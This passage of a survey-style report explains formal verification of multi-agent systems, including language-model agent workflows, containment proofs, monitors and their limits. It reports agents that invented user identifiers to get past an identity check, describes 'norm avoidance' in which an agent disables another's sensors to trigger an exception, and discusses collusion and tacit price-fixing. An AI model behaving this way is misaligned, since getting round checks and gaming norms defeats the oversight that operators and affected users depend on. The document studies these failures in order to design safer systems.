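| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 4.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 303 | 994 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4 | – | – | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| 5 | – | – | 9.63 | 9.22 |

Splitting the question into many smaller programs reduced the 303 seconds to 59, but this method never got beyond three steps. Even five steps cover only a fifth of the time before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

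A positive answer also does not guarantee that the agents can succeed using only what they know, because their strategies need not be uniform. In the model, a pilot knows only the aircraft's own climb rate and the current advisory, but the pilot's choice may depend on the exact altitude difference. This does not weaken negative answers, since a coalition that cannot succeed with the extra information cannot succeed without it.

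*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends earlier work by applying parameterised models, in which one template stands for any number of copies, to agents controlled by neural networks. It reduces the problem to checking systems with a bounded number of agents, and tests the method on a social dilemma game about guarding. The specifications come from a bounded fragment of CTL, so they cannot express what a coalition can ensure.

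### Exact probabilities for agents that take turns

More recent methods mostly fix every agent's policy. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) does this for games in which trained agents take turns. The state records whose turn it is, and the program queries that agent's network for an action. It then adds to the model only the states that this action can lead to. The result is a Markov chain, a graph in which each transition has a probability and no agent has a choice to make. Storm, an existing model checker, can then compute the probability of an event such as a collision.

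In a game where three agents collect coins on a small grid, the chain had 199 states, the probability of a collision was 0.36, and the check took 47 seconds. In a late stage of a Pokémon battle, one agent used its last healing potion with probability 0.65. A check of the complete battle did not finish within 24 hours.

The method also handled over 100 agents in a simple betting game, whereas an ordinary check of the complete model ran out of memory at 24. These numbers are not quite comparable, because the ordinary check computes the highest probability that any choice of policies could produce, while the method checks policies that are already fixed. With the policies fixed, the chain for 100 agents had only 100 states.

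The probabilities are exact for the given policies and model unless the policies randomise, in which case the program always takes the most likely action. Suppose that a always goes at start and b's network goes with probability 0.1. The robots then crash at the first step with probability 0.1, but the program would make b always wait and so compute this probability as zero.

### Proofs for agents with memory

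A recurrent network has a memory because it passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. Agent b could use this to count steps and work out when the corridor is clear. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) checks systems of such agents against formulas about every possible path. The agents' policies are fixed but the environment may vary, so a positive answer proves that the formula holds for everything the environment might do.

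Their program first computes rough upper and lower limits for every unit, step by step. These limits are sometimes enough to answer the question, and they always simplify the exact inequalities. For example, if the limits show that the other robot is at least 2.5 metres away, the unit above must have δ = 1, so the solver has one fewer variable to try.

For claims without a time limit, the problem is undecidable in general, but two techniques often help:

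- To refute "eventually", the program looks for a path that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal. If b's policy is to wait until a has passed, a path on which a never goes is an example.
- To prove "always", it looks for a set of safe states that contains all the initial states and that no step can leave.

If neither technique succeeds, the answer is "unknown".

In one test, a cart had to balance a pole. The program proved in 9.8 seconds that a policy with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole within 4.5 degrees of upright forever. For a policy with one layer of 32 units, two of four checks exceeded the 10,000-second limit. In a simulated moon landing, checks ten steps ahead took 396 to 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for the best earlier method. The proofs hold for simplified versions of the simulators, in which linear pieces replace the trigonometric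 functions.

The only test with several agents used teams of two and four that had to spread out over a set of landmarks. It checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, or keeps returning to one. The running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, and the test stopped at nine steps. The logic has no coalition operator, so it can express what the team will do but not what some of its agents could ensure.

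### Estimates for recurrent policies

Rough limits on a hidden state usually include combinations of numbers that no actual history could produce, so a check may report a failure that can never happen. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) therefore record hidden states during training and use them to train a second network to classify hidden states as feasible or not. Their program samples hidden states at random, keeps those the classifier accepts, and counts how often the policy then chooses an undesired action.

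A standard result in statistics gives the number of samples required. To estimate a proportion to within ε with a probability of error of at most η, it is enough to take

N ≥ ln(2/η) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.02 and η = 0.0005, this requires about 10,400 samples. The total error also includes the classifier's error, which takes a similar number of samples to measure.

In an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles, an estimated 13 per cent of feasible hidden states lead to a collision. Computing this estimate took 0.02 seconds, while a method that uses no sampling took over 17 minutes to produce nearly the same figure. Without the classifier, the estimate was 21 per cent. In a 16 × 16 grid, the estimate was 0.79 per cent with an error of up to 2.61 percentage points, so the true figure could be above 3 per cent.

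These figures give every feasible hidden state equal weight, however rarely it occurs, so they are not failure rates in operation. They also depend on how well the training data cover those states.

For a team, the method checks each agent separately and reports the highest failure rate. In a task where two agents have to push a box together, that rate was 1.7 per cent in the larger of two grids. If both agents failed that often but at different times, the team would fail twice as often. In the corridor, checking each robot separately does not work without a norm, because going is a mistake only if the other robot goes too. Once N1 is in force, going at start is wrong for b whatever a does, so checking b alone is enough to rule out a crash at the first step.

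### Searching for coordination failures

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents a method for finding situations in which a team of agents fails, rather than for proving or estimating anything about the team as a whole. The method applies to agents whose networks estimate the total reward still to come. Agents trained on a shared reward should make similar estimates in the same situation. If one estimates 100 and another estimates 20, something may be wrong, and the method runs a test from that situation. It saves computation by not simulating situations where the estimates agree.

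A run counted as a failure if its reward was in roughly the lowest 5 per cent of those from random testing. In a task where one agent tells another where to go, combining the method with a genetic search algorithm raised the failure rate from 5 to 18 per cent when the agents had trained with a shared network. When they had trained separately, the combination found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. In a coin-collecting game with separately trained agents, it gave no significant improvement.

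Low reward does not prove that the agents failed to coordinate, since a single agent may have acted badly. The method can also miss the typical failure in the corridor, where the robots crash. If each robot has learned the plan in which it goes first, both expect the same high reward, so their estimates agree even though they are about to collide.

The four approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Result | What the claim covers |
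|---|---|---|
| Gross | exact probability | all agents with fixed policies |
| Hosseini and colleagues | proof, counterexample or "unknown" | all agents with fixed policies, in a varying environment |
| Marzari and Marchesini | estimate with an error bound | single agents; the worst one stands for the team |
| Gross and colleagues | examples of failures | all agents with fixed policies |

None of them covers coalitions in the sense of ATL.

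### What remains unsolved for teams

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, find that the most mature tools check a single decision, such as whether a policy ever chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. Only three entries in their comparison cover more than one step, and multi-step methods have no standard benchmarks.

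For teams, they list several open problems. Nobody has a general account of when checking each agent separately guarantees that the team is safe. The corridor example shows that this can depend on the norm in force. It is also unclear how to handle coordination that exists only in the agents' hidden states, such as when two robots have learned to take turns without any explicit signal. Strategic opponents change both what the problem means and how hard it is. ATL was designed for such opponents, but the one tool above that combines it with neural networks handled at most five steps.

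The survey also mentions transformers, the architecture on which language models are based. Transformers use functions that are not made of linear pieces, so the translation into inequalities does not describe them exactly.

### Training agents to comply

A designer can also build norms into the training. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) proposes π-NoCCHIO, a system in which a component that reasons with explicit arguments supervises a learning agent. Stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the police can each contribute arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. The component weighs these arguments to decide whether the agent has broken a norm, and the agent learns from this decision as well as from its reward. Since writing all the arguments by hand is laborious, another algorithm extracts them from data.

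This approach suits norms with many exceptions, which are hard to write as a list of forbidden actions. After training, a checker can also test the finished policy against the explicit norms. Training alone doesn't guarantee compliance, because the agent may break a norm in a situation it never met in training. Alcaraz leaves formal guarantees to future work.

Alcaraz also describes a risk called norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game the norms instead of following them as the designer intended. Suppose N1 has an exception that allows b to go at start if a has broken down. If b can block a's sensors until a shuts down, b may learn to do this because it can then get through without breaking N1.

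An ability check can help here before training. The designer adds the blocking action and a fact a-broken to the model and checks ⟨⟨b⟩⟩F a-broken. If the formula is true, b can create its own exception, and the designer should rewrite the norm. If it is false, training cannot give b a reliable way to do so.

### Why retraining voids a proof

The inequalities that describe a network contain its weights. Retraining changes the weights, so an earlier proof does not cover the retrained network.

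Suppose that b goes if and only if the output x of the earlier unit, with z = 2d − 4, is at least 0.1. To prove that b never goes when the other robot is within 2 metres, the solver adds d ≤ 2 and x ≥ 0.1 to the four inequalities and finds that they have no solution. Now suppose that further training changes the 4 to a 3. At a distance of 1.8 metres, the output rises from 0 to 0.6, so b goes. The claim is now false, even though b might behave as before in almost every test.

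When a system has several agents, retraining one can invalidate results about the others. A proof that two trained robots, a and b, never crash depends on both networks, but a proof that b obeys N1 whatever a does depends only on b's network, so it remains valid if a is retrained. The second kind of proof is much more useful when different companies maintain the robots.

Some results don't depend on any policy. For example, N1 prevents crashes once b follows it because of how the corridor works, so retraining the robots doesn't change this result. The results about the two aircraft leave the pilots' choices open, but they depend on the networks that issue the advisories.

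If the check takes seconds, not hours, a designer who retrains often can repeat it each time. The alternative, called shielding, is to regiment the norm with a separate program that blocks forbidden actions before the robot carries them out. The guarantee then depends on this program and its sensors, not on the policy's weights. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated shielding mainly in small settings with finitely many states.

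## Checking teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that sends text to a language model, carries out the action the model chooses, such as searching a database or sending an email, and sends back the result. Language models are far larger than the networks in the tests above, but the software around them is ordinary code. That code determines what each agent can read, which tools it can use, who receives its messages and the order of the work.

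A designer can therefore model this software and leave the language models open, so that each agent may choose any action the software permits. The parts fit the definition of a concurrent game structure:

- An agent's tools and permissions are its available actions.
- Messages, files and other shared data are part of the state.
- The workflow, which determines what happens after each action, is the transition function.
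- The text that the software passes to an agent determines which states look the same to that agent.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design in which the last point holds exactly. Each agent has a role, and the software shows it only the data that role permits. The agent's next action depends only on this data and on outside responses, such as a language model's output.

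A rule that appears only in an agent's instructions is an obligation. The language model may disregard it, so the formal model should still include the actions the rule forbids. A designer should assume compliance only where the software enforces the rule, for example through a permission check, which is regimentation.

### An approval workflow with three agents

Suppose a company uses three agents to pay an invoice. Writer w drafts the payment, reviewer r approves the draft, and payer p sends the money. At each step, each agent either waits or tries to do its job. The software ignores attempts that come too early or too late, and locks the draft once r has approved it.

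| State | Attempt that has an effect | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| empty | w submits a draft | drafted |
| drafted | w revises the draft | drafted |
| drafted | r approves | approved |
| drafted | w revises and r approves at the same time | mismatched |
| approved | p pays | paid |
| mismatched | p pays | wrongly-paid |

In the state mismatched, r has approved the old text but the draft contains the new one. This makes ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬wrongly-paid false in the state empty. The checker returns a path on which w submits, w revises while r approves, and p pays, without any agent breaking a rule.

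To repair the workflow, the designer can make the software discard any approval that arrives together with a revision, so that the system stays in drafted. The results at empty are then:

| Claim | Formula | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong payment can occur | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬wrongly-paid | false | true |
| w and p can ensure payment without r's help | ⟨⟨w,p⟩⟩F paid | false | false |
| The whole team can ensure a correct payment | ⟨⟨w,r,p⟩⟩F paid | true | true |
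| A correct payment is certain | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F paid | false | false |

The first claim covers every combination of choices, so in the repaired workflow it holds even if the language models are careless, manipulated or colluding, or if the company replaces them with newer ones. It also doesn't depend on what the agents can see or remember, because the empty coalition has no strategy to choose. The undecidability result for hidden information therefore doesn't apply, and the checker only has to search for a path to a bad state.

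The claim that the whole team can ensure a correct payment does not establish that the invoice will get paid, which is what the company wants to know. The last row shows that it may not be, since any of the three agents may wait forever. The model leaves the agents free to choose their actions. This is cautious for a safety claim, because the model then includes every mistake they could make, but generous for a claim about ability, because it assumes that the coalition's members can pick the right action whenever the software permits it. The payment claim would therefore remain true even if r's language model never approved anything.

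The repair also makes the work easier to delay. In the original workflow, once there is a draft, r and p can ensure that some payment goes out, but in the repaired one, w can prevent this by revising the draft at every step.

### From the model to the running software

A proof about the model is useful only if the real software behaves like the model. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove a theorem that connects the two. They represent the AI as a procedure with no content, which may return any action of the permitted types. The theorem has two conditions:

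1. In an abstract model of the software, every sequence of actions is safe.
2. Every step of the real software matches a step of the abstract model with the same action and a corresponding outside effect, and whenever the abstract step is safe, so is the real one.

It follows, one step at a time, that the real software is safe whatever the AI does. Moon and Varshney proved this for PocketFlow, a small framework for building language-model agents, and a program checked the proof.

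The theorem has only one source of actions, but this is enough for a team because a single unrestricted source that chooses for w, r and p can produce exactly the same paths as three unrestricted agents.

The guarantee holds only if every outside effect passes through the modelled interface. If p also has a web browser, it may be able to pay through the bank's website, which the proof does not cover. The proof does not cover flaws in the operating system either, so Moon and Varshney recommend also running the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage. The proof also does not check r's judgement. If r accepts a forged invoice, the payment counts as approved.

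### What researchers have verified so far

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. One of the tools it covers, *Agentproof* (2026), extracts the workflow graph from software written in any of four common frameworks and checks it against rules such as "a human must review the work between these two actions". Of 18 workflows, 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent broke a rule requiring human review. The check takes less than a second for graphs with up to 5,000 nodes.

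Only two of the 38 studies verify systems of several agents, and neither uses ATL. One of them, *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to plan the work of several factory robots. The planning agent turns the plan into one automaton that covers all the robots, and a central controller searches it for violations of the safety rules, such as a part moving before another that has to go first. If the controller finds a violation, it sends the language model the sequence of events that led to it and asks for a new plan, up to a limited number of attempts. Lim and colleagues check the joint plan because a new plan can create dependencies between robots that no robot could detect alone.

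According to Dantas and colleagues, the other study places the language model inside a single finite-state machine and checks it with CTL. They criticise both studies for reducing a team to one process. This reduction loses nothing for a claim about every possible path, as long as the process includes all the ways the agents' actions can combine. But it leaves out which agent controls each choice, so these methods cannot check whether w and p could arrange a payment without r. Dantas and colleagues mention the ATL\* checker by Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli as a step towards closing this gap, although it assumes full information.

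Two entries in the survey's complexity table need correcting. One lists ATL with full information as polynomial in the number of agents, but it is polynomial in the size of the full game graph, which usually grows exponentially with the number of agents. The other lists ATL with hidden information as undecidable, but that result requires perfect recall, as the survey's text states.

Dantas and colleagues regard hidden information with perfect recall as the realistic case, because language-model agents do not see each other's reasoning. A language model can read only a limited amount of text, so its memory is limited, which would make the problem decidable in principle. This helps little in practice because a memory of just 1,000 bits has more than 10³⁰⁰ possible contents, and the checker would have to treat each as part of the state.

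### Safe teams that do not finish the job

Experiments are needed to measure how often a safe team fails at its task. In one study in the survey, software blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions by agents handling simulated customer requests, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the software blocked them, the agents often invented user identifiers to get past the identity check. The study tested only two open-weight language models, and nobody has replicated its figures.

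Blocking an action does not have to hinder the task this much. Another system in the survey makes the language model replace a forbidden action with a permitted one. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent and measured task success from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. In the approval workflow, when the software discards an approval, it could likewise show r the revised draft.

Some evidence suggests that workflows that pass formal checks perform better. *Lean4Agent* (2026) presents a method for checking whether a workflow's steps fit together under explicit assumptions. In tests with five language models on difficult programming and document tasks, workflows that passed the check outperformed those that failed by an average of 11.94 per cent.

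A reviewer's judgement also needs testing. *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh, 2025) compared a team of four specialised agents with a single agent on 200 questions about a Japanese privacy law. The team was right 72 per cent of the time and the single agent 51 per cent, but the team did no better on ambiguous cases. Both used GPT-3.5, so the scores are weak evidence about current language models.

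### Getting the formula right

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field. When the older language model GPT-4o translated English into a formal planning language on one benchmark, its output was well-formed 96.1 per cent of the time but correct only 24.8 per cent.

Translation into ATL has gone better. In the tests by Aruta and colleagues that produced the scores of 84 and 86 per cent, training on 765 examples raised the best small language model's score from 46 to 84 per cent. Sentences with two readings remained difficult, because a correct answer has to include a formula for each. The best small model got 63 per cent of these right and the best commercial model 68 per cent, but these figures are rough because the test contained only 31 such sentences. Both models got at least 85 per cent of the other sentences right.

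The scores also depend on which language model does the marking. The chosen marker's marks matched those of human experts on 82 per cent of 598 answers, a sample chosen to include many disputed cases. When GPT-5.4 marked its own formulas, it gave them 63 per cent instead of 86. It had rejected many formulas that differed from the reference answer only in the name of a fact.

In the approval workflow, the wrong reading could hide a security problem. Suppose the requirement is "The writer and the payer must not be able to make a payment". This could mean either of two things:

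- ¬⟨⟨w⟩⟩F paid ∧ ¬⟨⟨p⟩⟩F paid: neither can ensure a payment alone.
- ¬⟨⟨w,p⟩⟩F paid: they cannot ensure one together.

Suppose the software accepts an approval from anyone except the draft's writer. The first formula is true, since w cannot approve its own draft and p cannot write one. The second is false, because w can submit a draft that p then approves and pays. A designer worried about collusion who checked only the first formula would wrongly conclude that the workflow was safe.

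Even a faithful translation can miss a fault. "No payment without approval" seems to be the right requirement for the original workflow, and a designer might write it as

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((paid ∨ wrongly-paid) → r-approved),

where r-approved means that r has approved a draft. This formula is true even in the original workflow, because before a wrong payment r did approve a draft, only an earlier version of it.

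Moon and Varshney use language models to write specifications, and their system rejects any that are trivially true or don't distinguish correct software from faulty software. A designer can do something similar by deliberately adding a fault to the model and checking whether the formula becomes false. The formula above would detect a payer who needs no approval at all, but not the outdated approval, so the test covers only the faults the designer thinks of.

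### Narrower checks that work today

The wrong payment in the original workflow is an instance of a common problem. A language model may take seconds or minutes to respond, and other agents can change shared data in the meantime. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a travel date of 14 June and begins to draft a flight booking. Before it finishes, the user changes the date to 21 June, but the agent books the flight for the 14th, even though every component has worked as intended.

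Khan defines four such anomalies. An agent may act on outdated data, plan to use a tool that is no longer available, or rely on output that another agent later withdraws. Outside effects may also occur in the wrong order. For each anomaly, Khan built a detector and proved that it raises an alarm exactly when the definition applies. Khan also reproduced a related fault in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, where one update to shared data silently overwrote another.

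Software can prevent writes based on outdated data by locking the data while an agent works, or by checking that nothing relevant has changed before it saves the result. The repaired approval workflow uses such a check. In Khan's tests, this kind of check added about 8 per cent to the amount of text the language models processed on one workload, with no clear increase on the others. Locking multiplied the amount by up to 1.6 with one language model and up to 2.3 with another.

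The proofs assume that a language model always gives the same output for the same input. If it does not, the detectors can miss anomalies. The detectors also do not determine what a coalition can ensure.

Other software checks what agents say to each other. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) place a program between two negotiating agents to test each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it. The program is fast enough for live use because it does not examine every way the negotiation could go. They ran 30 negotiations under each condition with each of two language models. With free conversation, the agents reached agreement about 97 per cent of the time with one model and 93 per cent with the other. With a fixed message format, they always agreed. Adding the checks then made the results less variable. In a third task, three agents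 had to divide goods fairly and succeeded only 4.2 per cent of the time.

Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which honest bidding is the best strategy whatever the others do. One language model bid its true value in all 30 trials, while the other usually came close but bid its exact value in only one. The auctions and fines discussed earlier rely on agents responding to incentives as the theory predicts, so a designer would have to test this for each language model.

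Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. A monitor can stop p from paying without approval, but it cannot determine in advance whether the team might get stuck.

### Thousands of agents

Researchers have mostly checked what coalitions can ensure in systems with fewer than a dozen agents. For a team of 10,000 agents, the number of combined states would have more than 3,000 digits, even if each agent could only be busy or idle.

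Some safety claims can still be proved at this scale. Moon and Varshney's argument covers one action at a time without listing the combined states, so the number of agents makes no difference if all 10,000 act through the same interface and it handles their requests one by one. A designer could use this argument to prove that no agent can publish a file without approval. Finding out which groups of agents could block the work would require a much simpler model, such as one that treats agents with the same role as interchangeable.

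Some failures occur only at the level of the group. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) studies harms that arise from interaction and that nobody could deduce from the behaviour of single components. In one scenario, AI agents trading on an electricity market may destabilise prices by all reacting in the same way, or keep prices high without agreeing to do so. The scenarios are constructed, so they do not show how often such failures happen.

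Checking each agent separately would miss these failures, but a model of the whole group can reveal some of them. Suppose the company runs 1,000 copies of the approval workflow, each limited to paying out 100 euros. Even if every copy respects its limit, together they can pay out 100,000 euros at once. A checker will find this if the model includes the total payout, and the software can then enforce a limit on it.

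Tacit price-fixing is harder to prevent because each price may be legal on its own, so the interface has no forbidden action to block. A checker that lets the agents choose any price will find that they could keep prices high, as sellers in almost any market could. Whether they are likely to do so depends on how the language models behave, which this kind of formal model leaves open by design.
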